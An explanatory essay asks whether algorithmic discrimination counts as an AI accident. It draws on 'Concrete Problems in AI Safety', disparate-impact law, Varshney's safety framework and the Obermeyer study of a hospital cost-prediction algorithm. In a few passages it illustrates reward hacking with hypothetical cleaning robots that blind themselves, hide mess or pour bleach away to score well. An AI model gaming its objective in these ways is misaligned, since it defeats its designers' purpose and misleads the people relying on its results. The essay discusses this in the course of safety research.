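# Whether algorithmic discrimination counts as an AI accident

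## What counts as discrimination and what counts as an accident

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system produces or passes on wrongful disadvantage to people in a protected group, which is a group the law shields from discrimination, defined for example by race, sex or age. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use automated systems to score people, and some of these systems have disadvantaged women or Black people without anyone asking for that. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent harm from AI systems, call unintended harm from a badly designed system an accident. It is disputed whether algorithmic discrimination is an accident in this sense or a different kind of harm.

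A hiring example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* shows why it is not obvious what counts as discrimination and what counts as an accident. An employer wants software that predicts which applicants will succeed as software engineers, and developers train it on the records of past staff. In those records, graduates of Wellesley, Smith and other women's colleges did not succeed in the job, so the software learns to give lower scores to applicants from five such colleges. Women lose interviews even if the records never listed anyone's sex and no manager wanted fewer women. The example is loosely based on a real case, and *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) lists Amazon's recruiting tool, which penalised women, among the scandals that made the public aware of the problem.

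### Bias, unequal outcomes and wrongs

People often call such software "biased", a word with at least three meanings. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use it for any deviation from a standard, so a system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the narrowest case, statistical bias, an estimate departs from the true value in the population. Statistical bias need not be bad. Danks and London imagine developers who deliberately train a health-care allocation system on data that depict the population as it ought to be, because accurate data would help to preserve an unjust status quo. A system can also give statistically unbiased predictions and still be morally objectionable, as Edenberg and Wood (2023) point out in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*.

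An unequal outcome is only a difference between groups in who gets what. Danks and London cite US labour figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population. Neither is enough to establish whether anybody did wrong, although Danks and London think the aerospace figure is better evidence of wrongdoing, given the history of workplace discrimination against women.

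The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts by defining discrimination against people as disadvantaging them because of some trait they have. Discrimination in this sense isn't necessarily wrong, and moral philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong when it is. Some say it is wrong because it harms the victim or contributes to a pattern that keeps a whole group down. Others say it is wrong because it is disrespectful. On the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's version of this view, a person disrespects others by failing to give their interests proper weight when deciding what to do.

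If harm makes discrimination wrong, an unintended disparity can be as wrong as a planned one. Software has no mind and so can't be hostile, but Eidelson's version of the disrespect theory plausibly covers a developer's carelessness too. A developer who never checked how the software scored women may have given their interests too little weight, which is wrong even if the developer did not foresee the disparity at all. The same event can therefore be both an accident and wrongful discrimination.

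In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. Edenberg and Wood apply both terms to software. They count it as disparate treatment when an algorithm explicitly uses a protected trait, or when someone intends it to sort people by one, and as disparate impact when an algorithm has a disproportionate effect that no business need justifies. They quote the Supreme Court's older description of disparate impact, practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

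The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Texas Dept. of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015) that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. The vote was five to four, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that had argued for the result, and the doctrine remains contested. Justice Kennedy reasoned that a statute covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to the actor's state of mind. According to *Fair Housing Act*, a law firm's note on the ruling, even a justified practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the same interest equally well.

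Disparate treatment and disparate impact can each be intended or accidental. The encyclopedia's entry on discrimination describes an employer who fires everyone shorter than five foot ten. Most of the people he fires will be women, though the rule is only about height. He may have adopted it with no thought of women, or because he dislikes them and wants a pretext. A manager with an unconscious prejudice can unintentionally treat women worse because they are women.

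Courts have also required strong evidence before finding discriminatory intent behind a neutral rule. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a hiring preference for veterans, almost all of whom were men at the time. It declined to treat veteran status as a stand-in for sex because there was no evidence that the legislature had adopted the preference to exclude women. A court would probably also find no discriminatory intent in the case of the employer with the women's-college problem, and the employer would face a disparate-impact claim instead.

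### Two definitions of an accident

The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard account of accidents in machine learning. It lists fairness as a related topic, outside its five accident problems, and defines "accident" in two different ways.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident in its abstract as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design an AI system poorly. In its introduction, the poor design consists of specifying the wrong objective function, being careless about the learning process, or making some other error in implementing machine learning. The paper later describes an accident "very broadly" as a situation in which a human designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for it gave harmful and unexpected results.

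The first definition uses the word "unintended", while the second uses "unexpected". Suppose the employer's analysts warn that the software will cut the number of women interviewed, and the employer, who has nothing against women, goes ahead to save money. The harm is unintended, in the sense that nobody was aiming at it, but everybody expected it, so it can be an accident only on the first definition. The broad definition also doesn't require poor design, only a gap between the task the designer had in mind and the result.

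The rest of the vocabulary is easiest to learn from the fictional office-cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues use throughout their paper. Like other learning systems, the robot adjusts its behaviour to make some quantity as large or as small as possible. The formal statement of that quantity is its objective function. Training optimises only this function, so anything else the designers intended has no effect unless it gets into the formula or the data.

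Suppose a robot's designers reward it only for moving a box across a room, and a vase is in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and the objective function includes nothing about vases. This is a side effect, meaning harm that a system causes, while pursuing its task, to something its objective function leaves out. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also damage electrical sockets or walls, and they could never list everything that needs a penalty.

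Reward hacking is a different failure, in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can shut off its vision or cover the mess with something opaque. A related problem arises when designers reward a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. They might notice that a robot that cleans well also uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for bleach use. The robot can then pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it the target.

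All of these can lead to specification failure, a mismatch between a system's formal objective and what its designers wanted. Distributional shift is a different kind of failure, in which the objective may be sound but the data the system learned from differ from the data it receives in use. A robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash an office pet with soap because it has never encountered one. Amodei and colleagues stress that such systems often perform badly with high confidence, so the people in charge get no warning. Their two remaining problems are objectives that take too much time or effort to check often, and harm done while a system experiments, as when the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet.

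Most of this applies easily to hiring. The encyclopedia's entry on algorithmic fairness describes an employer who wants reliable staff but cannot measure reliability, and so relies on references from previous employers. If those employers judged women more harshly than men for the same absences, the references are a proxy that underrates women, and software trained on them will reproduce the error. Software trained on one kind of applicant and then used to score another faces distributional shift. Side effects fit less well. Women's chances are like the vase in that the objective function has no term for them, but the vase was only in the robot's path, whereas sorting applicants is the software's task.

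### Four tests

The two definitions yield three questions to put to any case of algorithmic discrimination, and critics of the whole approach supply a fourth.

1. **Intention:** was the disparity unintended?
2. **Departure:** did the system depart from what its designers wanted?
3. **Fault:** can the harm be traced to a fault in the objective, the data or the learning process?
4. **Remedy:** would correcting that fault remove the wrong?

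The intention test separates accidents from misuse, in which someone intends harm and uses an AI system to cause it. The test can be hard to apply because most systems involve several parties, whose intentions may differ. A vendor may not have known about a disparity that suited its customer. The classification can also change over time. An employer who learns in March that its software marks down women, and is still using it in September, has a much weaker claim that the harm in September is an accident.

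The departure test requires some evidence of what the designers wanted. Amodei and colleagues allow the objective to be informal, which is realistic but makes it easier for designers to reinterpret what they wanted after the event. Hardly anyone whose product turns out to discriminate will admit to having wanted that. Better evidence comes from what they did beforehand, such as what they told the developers to optimise, which groups they checked and what error they were prepared to accept. If a firm asked for applicants resembling its past successes and got them, the result did not depart from its objective.

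Danks and London list five sources of bias that are useful for applying the fault test: the training data, the choice of which information to use, the processing itself, the use of a system in a setting it was not built for, and the misreading of its output. In the last two cases, the software may be working as designed and the mistake may be the user's. Whether the maker or the user is at fault can depend on what the maker intended. For example, a self-driving car trained only on American data will do badly in Britain, where people drive on the left. If its makers meant it for the whole world, they chose the wrong data, but if they meant it for the United States, the fault lies with whoever shipped it to Britain.

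Some cases have no such fault. A bank's lending software might have accurate figures on income and wealth and no information about race. The average Black person in the United States has less of both than the average white person, so the software scores the average Black applicant lower. The data are right, the bank did want to predict repayment, and the training worked. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that if past injustice produced the gap, the bank has a moral reason not to compound that injustice, though other reasons may outweigh it. Calling the objective faulty because it left justice out would make every unjust result a design fault by definition, and the test would no longer distinguish between cases.

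The remedy test comes from people who think calling algorithmic discrimination an accident is misleading even when the term fits. Birhane, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports the objection that the term "algorithmic bias" is so abstract that it removes responsibility, making harms look like accidental side effects when they are products of oppressive systems. She also cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who holds that bias against racial minorities is often built in and hidden by talk of progress and efficiency. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) argues that the field must reform its method of studying fairness, which now relies on conflicting mathematical definitions, if algorithms are to promote justice.

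The hiring software illustrates their worry. Suppose the developers delete the rule about women's colleges. The software may then rely on whether an applicant majored in mathematics, a subject that schools and families steer men towards more than women. In that case, the developers would have repaired a fault, but mostly the same women would still be denied interviews.

A case that passes the tests of intention, departure and fault but fails the remedy test is still an accident in the 2016 sense, because the 2016 definitions do not require that fixing an accident put everything right. If a badly maintained bus crashes on a route that should never have existed, the crash is still an accident. But when a case fails the remedy test, even a complete account of the accident leaves out part of the wrong, possibly the larger part.

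### What depends on the answer

The most immediate issue is blame. Amodei and colleagues think it is unfruitful to attribute bad objective functions merely to the incompetence of individual designers, and prefer to look for general causes that make the right objective hard to choose. This approach is sensible for research, but it can sound like an excuse in a dispute over a lost job. Edenberg and Wood warn that companies may deflect responsibility by pointing to the algorithm's decision-making powers. Disparate-impact law gives companies less room to do so, because a claimant need not prove intent. An employer can rebut a charge of bad motive by showing that the disparity was an honest mistake, but must still justify the practice.

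The classification also affects whom the employer consults. If the hiring software uses a faulty proxy, the employer needs someone who can find a better measure and retrain the model. If the problem is that the firm's idea of a successful engineer came from decades of hiring men, the employer needs to ask lawyers, managers and applicants what should replace it, because a machine-learning specialist has no particular authority on that question.

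Remedies vary in the same way. Danks and London argue that no single response suits every bias. Developers can sometimes compensate with a technical adjustment, but in other cases the people who use the output have to change how they use it. Birhane describes a more recent shift in research from repairing systems to asking whether some of them should be used at all. An engineer who treats the disparity as a bug will rarely consider withdrawing the system, because engineers fix bugs to keep a program running.

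## Where the 2016 safety agendas put fairness, and why

Amodei and colleagues use the word "fairness" three times outside their list of references. They name it among the concerns raised by recent advances in AI, say they strongly support work on it, and give it one line in a list of related topics near the end. They never argue that discrimination is not an accident. Readers have to infer any reasons for leaving it out from the rest of the paper and from an interview that Dario Amodei, its first author, gave later that summer.

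### The line in the text

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" first separates fairness from accidents in its introduction. It supports work on "privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", then turns to "another class of problem", which is accidents. "Another" may mean that unfairness and accidents are different kinds of thing, or only that they are different subjects for a paper. The surrounding paragraphs don't settle which.

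Section 8, "Related Efforts", separates fairness from accidents less firmly. It ends with a list headed "Related Problems in Safety", which covers privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Each topic gets a question and a few citations, and the question for fairness is how to make sure that machine-learning systems don't discriminate. The paper says that many such topics "are closely related to or overlap with the issue of accidents", but it doesn't say which ones. The heading is also ambiguous, since it could mean problems within safety or problems related to safety but outside it. Earlier, the paper treats "AI safety" as the public's name for reducing accident risk, and under that usage every safety problem is an accident problem.

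Security and abuse both involve someone who means harm, so they fall outside accidents by definition. A footnote illustrates security with a criminal who fools a face-recognition system, and abuse with one who trains a system to break into websites. Intent doesn't explain why fairness and privacy are also on the list, since unfairness and breaches of privacy can happen without anyone meaning harm.

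The six papers cited for fairness range from *Discrimination-Aware Data Mining* (2008), by Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, to *Hiring by Algorithm* (2016), by Ifeoma Ajunwa and colleagues. Several propose technical repairs. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), by Richard Zemel and colleagues, recodes the data to hide who belongs to the protected group. Both methods change what a system optimises or what it learns from. Amodei and his co-authors propose the same sort of change to stop a robot from breaking vases. The fairness researchers whose work they knew were already, in practice, looking for faults in objectives and data.

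### Reasons for the split, stated and inferred

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents five problems selected for being concrete, "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. The requirement of readiness cannot have ruled out fairness, because researchers were already running experiments on it.

Relevance to advanced systems may better explain where "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" places fairness. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. The paper predicts that accidents will matter more as such systems spread, their environments become more complex and people give them more autonomy. It says that systems that only recommend something to a human user, such as speech software, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", and contrasts them with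 a machine that runs an industrial process, where people may be unable to step in. A credit score or a risk score for a judge is also a recommendation, so by this standard it would look fairly harmless.

But the remark is a weak reason for excluding discrimination. The paper presents autonomy as amplifying safety problems and says plainly that such problems can exist without it. It also covers supervised learning, the method behind most scoring software, in which a system learns from labelled examples. A human can correct only the errors they can see. A loan officer's job is to look at one application at a time, and each refusal may seem reasonable. The disparity shows up only when someone adds up thousands of decisions by group.

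"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may have left fairness to others because it already had a literature and didn't need another agenda. That would be a sensible reason, but it would also apply to safe exploration, the problem of systems that do damage while they experiment. The paper includes that problem even though it calls it "arguably the most studied" of its topics.

Another possible reason is that the agenda focused on future systems. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Discrimination was already more than a minor issue in June 2016. A month earlier, the news organisation ProPublica had published evidence of racial bias in a risk score that some American judges used. Because the agenda was meant to draw attention to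 problems that would grow, there was less reason to include one already in the newspapers.

Amodei's interview suggests that fairness was treated separately from accidents more because researchers specialise than because the problems differ in kind. Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, interviewed him for a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. According to Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, Amodei said that he too was interested in fairness, and that people differ in how much they focus on each social impact. When Baum brought up engineers who think such matters are somebody else's job, Amodei was fairly relaxed about it, because "research is a process of specialization", provided that enough people in the field took an interest. He also said he wanted the paper to offer something concrete between the work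 on how machine learning goes wrong, which was scattered across applications, and warnings from writers such as Nick Bostrom about machines smarter than humans.

He did at one point list the risks separately. He told Baum that everybody agrees we should prevent AI systems from doing things "that we didn't intend", and that everybody agrees we should prevent them from treating people unfairly. This seems to exclude unfair treatment from the unintended things, but he was listing topics aloud, and that reading doesn't fit the example he had used twice in the same conversation.

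### Examples on both sides of the line

In 2015 Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Amodei, who was at Google at the time, told Baum that the episode strengthened his interest in safety. He later used it to explain distributional shift. He said that much of the training data showed white people, and that it also included monkeys but no people with a different skin colour, so the software made a terrible guess when it should have signalled that the picture was unfamiliar. This is a clear case of an accident in the paper's sense, because nobody at Google intended the label and Amodei traced it to the training data. The label was also a racial insult that fell on one group. If the event is a standard example of both an accident and algorithmic bias, the two classes overlap.

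The published paper has milder examples of the same kind. To test whether a system can detect when its output is unreliable, Amodei and colleagues propose training speech software on a standard dataset and then giving it noisy and accented speech. Existing systems transcribed such speech badly and were usually overconfident. Engineers can treat accents and background noise alike, as departures from the training data, but an accent often goes with national origin, which American employment law protects. If an employer screened applicants by automated telephone interview, the same calibration problem would expose the employer to a discrimination claim.

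"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gives the example of a language model that produces offensive text while treating it as unproblematic. The paper doesn't specify whom the text offends. Much offensive text insults people for their race, religion or sex, and in those cases the failure is hard to distinguish from bias.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding "negative externalities", the economist's term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Its ideal is a system that understands everyone its actions affect and avoids harming their interests. Those people would include a rejected job applicant and a patient whom a model wrongly ranks as healthy.

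The remedies for side effects proposed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" fit discrimination badly. One is to penalise a system for changing its environment, measured as the distance between the present state and some baseline, because the world is already fairly good by human standards and a random change will probably make it worse. This is reasonable when the side effect is a broken vase. But hiring software that keeps choosing men, in a firm that has always chosen men, changes very little and would incur almost no penalty, while software that began to hire women in large numbers might incur a heavy one. When the existing state is unjust, penalising change helps preserve the injustice. This is a better reason for treating discrimination separately than any the paper gives, although it counts against only one family of remedies and doesn't affect the paper's definition of an accident.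 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later went further, arguing from real incidents that the paper's vocabulary needs a wider, socio-technical frame.

### A definition of safety that includes fairness

Some researchers never separated fairness from safety. Five months before "Concrete Problems" came out, Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, wrote *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), an agenda that used loans and prison sentences as central examples. He borrowed his definition of safety from engineers and risk theorists, who needed one that applied to bridges, toys and chemical plants.

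Under Varshney's definition, an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost to people passes some threshold, so a blurred video is not a safety issue. Risk is the expected cost of harm, which can be calculated when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown because people lack knowledge they could in principle obtain. Safety means reducing both. Varshney argues that standard machine learning deals only with risk, because it minimises average error on the training data and assumes no distributional shift.

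He then sorts applications into two types. Type A covers decisions with serious consequences for people, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and sentencing. The data for these decisions may not be representative and a system may make only a few predictions, so uncertainty is also high. Type B covers low-stakes predictions on a huge scale, such as which news story to show first.

Varshney puts speech transcription in Type B, so he and "Concrete Problems" agree on that example. They disagree about software that advises a lender or a judge. "Concrete Problems" ranks systems by how directly they control the world, whereas Varshney ranks them by what a bad outcome does to a person, so it makes little difference to his ranking that a human makes the final decision.

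Varshney also uses loans to show that harm depends on whose point of view is counted. An applicant wants approval whatever her ability to repay. The lender wants to approve only those likely to repay, and society wants the lender not to discriminate against protected groups. The usual measure of error reflects the lender's view, so a model can do what its training rewarded and still be unsafe in Varshney's sense.

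In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) extended the scheme that October to surgical robots and self-driving cars, and added parole decisions to Type A. They also described a project of Varshney's to predict which poor households in rural India would repay loans for solar panels. The available data included the applicant's surname, which in that region strongly indicates religion and caste. They wrote that using it "even if it helped accuracy" might have created a hazardous situation. The word "hazardous" puts caste discrimination in the same category as flammable gas in an airship, and one of their general strategies for safety is to leave the hazard out of the design. But they declined to count a biased advertisement for a lower-paid job as a safety issue, because they considered its harm delayed and hypothetical.

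Varshney's definition of safety was respectable and had room for fairness in early 2016, so leaving fairness out was a choice. But the definition doesn't prove that discrimination is an accident. Like disparate-impact law, it has no condition about intent, so it covers a lender who discriminates on purpose as readily as one who does so by mistake.

### The fairness ratio, and an error in it

Varshney gave the idea a formula. Engineers build in safety factors: a cable rated for one tonne may in fact hold five. He proposed that fairness works like a safety factor too, because the risk of harm to a protected group should not exceed the risk to others by more than some multiple. If L is the cost of harm to a person from the system's decision, and E[L] is its average, the constraint ought to be

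$$\frac{E[L \mid \text{protected group}]}{E[L \mid \text{everyone else}]} \;\le\; \frac{5}{4}$$

Suppose the only harm that counts is refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it, and each such refusal is 1 unit of harm. A lender wrongly refuses 18 of every 100 applicants in the protected group and 12 of every 100 others. Average harm is 0.18 in the protected group and 0.12 in the other, so the ratio is 1.5, which exceeds the ceiling of 1.25. The lender could comply by reducing wrongful refusals in the protected group to 15 per 100. It could also comply by increasing them for everyone else, though that would help nobody.

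Instead of this ceiling, the January paper requires the ratio of harms to have "a minimum value such as 4/5", and the October version repeats the requirement. The lender in the example would pass, since its ratio of 1.5 is above 0.8. A lender that wrongly refused 60 protected applicants per 100 would have a ratio of 5 and also pass, while one that wrongly refused only 9 per 100 would have a ratio of 0.75 and fail. Varshney evidently meant to set a maximum, because his next sentence says the constraint keeps the risk for protected groups from being much higher than the risk for others.

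Varshney's 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment regulation, which concerns selection, a good outcome. The regulation, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A floor is right for jobs and loans because being selected less often is the disadvantage. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) also uses a floor, dividing the disadvantaged group's chance of a favourable decision by the privileged group's chance and flagging anything below 0.80. Varshney cites *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) for the idea, in which Michael Feldman and colleagues adapted the rule for algorithms. He replaced the favourable outcome with harm but kept the inequality in the same direction.

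Inverting the four-fifths rule into a 5/4 ceiling on harms corrects the direction but doesn't reproduce the original rule. If a bank approves 90% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of approvals is about 0.95, well above four-fifths. The refusal rates are 10% and 5%, a ratio of 2, which is far over the 5/4 ceiling. Counting harms is a much stricter test when most applicants succeed and a much looser one when most fail. Someone has to decide which to count, and that choice can't be made by mathematics alone.

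The printed formula is also flawed because it adds up the harm to each group without dividing by the group's size. If the protected group is a tenth of all applicants and everyone suffers the same harm, the ratio is one-ninth. The ratio would not exceed a ceiling of 5/4 until members of that group suffered about eleven times as much harm per person as other applicants. The corrected version above avoids this by using averages.

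Even a correct ratio doesn't show whether anyone did wrong, since an employer may be able to justify the disparity. But an engineer can test the ratio before release.

### Other agendas of the time

The best-known research agenda before "Concrete Problems" did not cover algorithmic discrimination. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the programme behind an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Their legal and ethical topics include driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They mention race, class and gender once, under labour-market forecasting, where they warn that automation could widen income gaps along those lines. The warning is about who loses work to machines, and the agenda does not mention software that chooses between applicants.

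Discrimination would still have fit their technical categories. They distinguish verification, which is about whether engineers built the system right, from validity, which is about whether they built the right system. A proof about a system shows that "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour meets certain requirements". Even when the proof holds, the result can be bad because the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements were wrong. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner, told to pick up as much dirt as possible, that empties its container and cleans up the same dirt again.

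Recruitment software can go wrong because the mix of applicants changes or because it is required to find people like past hires. Russell and colleagues add that nobody can verify the requirement, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against. In their view, what good behaviour means in a given field is an ethical question that engineers must answer with others. They seem to have had cars in mind, but the point applies at least as much to hiring.

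The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House released in October 2016, covers fairness and safety in one chapter and separates them by what a system does. In the report, decisions about people raise concerns about justice and fairness, and control of physical equipment raises concerns about safety. This is close to the distinction between recommending and controlling in "Concrete Problems", which the report quotes at length in its safety section, including the cleaning robot example. Amodei had spoken at one of the workshops that informed the report.

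After separating fairness from safety, the Council says that "the challenges of fairness and safety are related" at a technical level, because people in both fields try to avoid unintended consequences and gather evidence that failures are unlikely. It calls it a "common misconception" that software is biased if and only if its developers are. Well-meaning developers can produce biased systems because they don't understand the systems well enough to prevent the bias.

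The report uses an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. A website wants to detect false names, and its model learns that a first name which occurs only once in the data is probably made up. That rule works well for most users, but it can fail for a small minority with its own first names. If the minority has 500 people and the majority has 50,000, a name that one person in 500 has will occur about a hundred times in the majority and about once in the minority. The model then flags real people as fakes, and the site may close their accounts. This happens because the group is small, even though the data represent the population accurately and nobody treated the minority's names differently. By the tests of intention, departure and fault, this is an accident, and the fault lies in a rule that treats a rare name as a sign of a false one. The Council puts the example in its section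 on fairness.

The Council puts the "gorilla" captions there too, although Amodei had used them to explain a safety problem. Their diagnoses differ slightly. Amodei stressed the training data, while the Council stresses testing, because the model had scored well on photographs overall and a specific check on how it labelled human faces could have caught the error. The two diagnoses are compatible, and either would fit in an accident investigation.

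People who worried mainly about very powerful AI focused on other parts of the report. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies that risk, quotes the passages on general AI and forecasting and notes the use of "Concrete Problems", but omits the pages on fairness. It also reprints four research topics that Bostrom's institute at Oxford had recommended to the government, including reward hacking and the oversight of learning systems but not discrimination. Nobody in these documents argues against working on fairness, but long-term safety researchers and fairness researchers had separate lists of topics.

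Meanwhile, a law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), described discrimination in terms that safety engineers would have recognised. In it, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that discrimination by data mining is almost always unintentional, emerging from the use of an algorithm without any programmer having chosen it. They traced the problem to steps like choosing what the software should predict, collecting and labelling examples, and selecting which facts about a person to use. They also allowed for deliberate discrimination, which they called masking, where a prejudiced employer uses the data to conceal their intent. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* still cites them on how disparate impact translates into algorithmic terms.

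Barocas and Selbst argued that the lack of intent made matters worse for the victims, because it left them with only a disparate impact claim. An employer can answer that claim by showing that a practice predicts performance at work. The software is designed to find what predicts performance, so an employer could discriminate by accident and still have a good defence.

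## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra doctor's appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. One widely used product predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year and treated that figure as a measure of need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that the product ranked Black patients behind healthier white patients. This case fits the 2016 description of a wrong objective more closely than most cases of algorithmic discrimination do.

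The study doesn't name the product. Government Technology, a trade publication, identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, whose parent company, UnitedHealth Group, also owns the largest US health insurer. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### How the software ranked patients

The software used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and detailed costs, but its developers left out race. Spending was the label, the outcome that developers train a model to predict.

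The study used data from a large academic hospital, which automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, it sent information to the patient's own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

Outside researchers can rarely see how commercial software works, but this team had the scores, the inputs, the objective function and the patients' medical records. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, classified by the race they reported to the hospital. All were insured, so a lack of insurance can't explain the results.

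To find out whether the scores tracked need, the team used measures of health that didn't come from spending. They counted the active chronic conditions in each patient's records. They also looked at vital signs and laboratory results, such as blood pressure and HbA1c, a blood test that shows how well a patient's diabetes is controlled.

### Sicker at the same score

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier trials and long-term studies to calculate that the difference in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in death rates, and that the difference in diabetes severity implied a 30% difference.

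The researchers then simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced white patients above the 97th-percentile cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health, which a model would not have in advance. The simulation only replaced white patients with Black patients, so it never gave a place to a sick white patient whose score was too low. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents the figure as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. In the same study as the simulation, when a model was trained to predict health, the Black share of the top group was 26.7%.

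### Why better prediction would not have helped

As a forecast of cost, the software was close to unbiased. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Statisticians call this property calibration. A score R is calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both:

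$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

The software roughly met this condition when Y was cost and failed it when Y was health. It could not meet the condition for both, because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. For patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference in the sample was $1,801 a year.

Suppose, for example, that a health system spends $1,000 per unit of need on patients in group A and $800 on patients in group B, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted cost reaches $8,000. A patient in group A is admitted with a need of 8, while a patient in group B must have a need of 10. If one patient from each group has a need of 9, their predicted costs are $9,000 and $7,200, so only the patient in group A gets a place.

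Now suppose the developers collect far more data, and the software comes to predict every patient's cost to the dollar. The cut-offs are still 8 and 10. With perfect prediction, a patient with a score of R has a need of R/1,000 in group A and R/800 in group B, so the gap in need at any score is

$$\frac{R}{800} - \frac{R}{1000} = \frac{R}{4000}$$

The gap grows from 2 units at $8,000 to 4 units at $16,000, so it is widest among the costliest patients, whom the programme is meant to serve.

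Ranking patients by need removes the gap without adding places. Suppose each group has seven patients, one at each level of need from 6 to 12. The cost cut-off admits five patients from group A and three from group B. If the programme fills the same eight places by need, it admits four from each group, and a group B patient with a need of 9 replaces the group A patient with a need of 8.

Amodei and colleagues describe a wrong objective as one that leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, as happened here. This failure is simpler than reward hacking, in which the system itself breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a robot rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain instead of cleaning. In the hospital data, the link between cost and need was already weaker for Black patients before anyone trained the software.

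The spending gap was also hard to see. Black patients in the sample had higher average medical bills than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, so a comparison of average bills alone would have shown no sign of underspending. Dividing the bills by the average number of active conditions gives roughly $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients, although the comparison is crude because healthy people have medical bills too. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds.

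### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3% and shows their share of the whole test group's costs and illness.

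| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. That group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, which matters to a buyer concerned mainly with spending.

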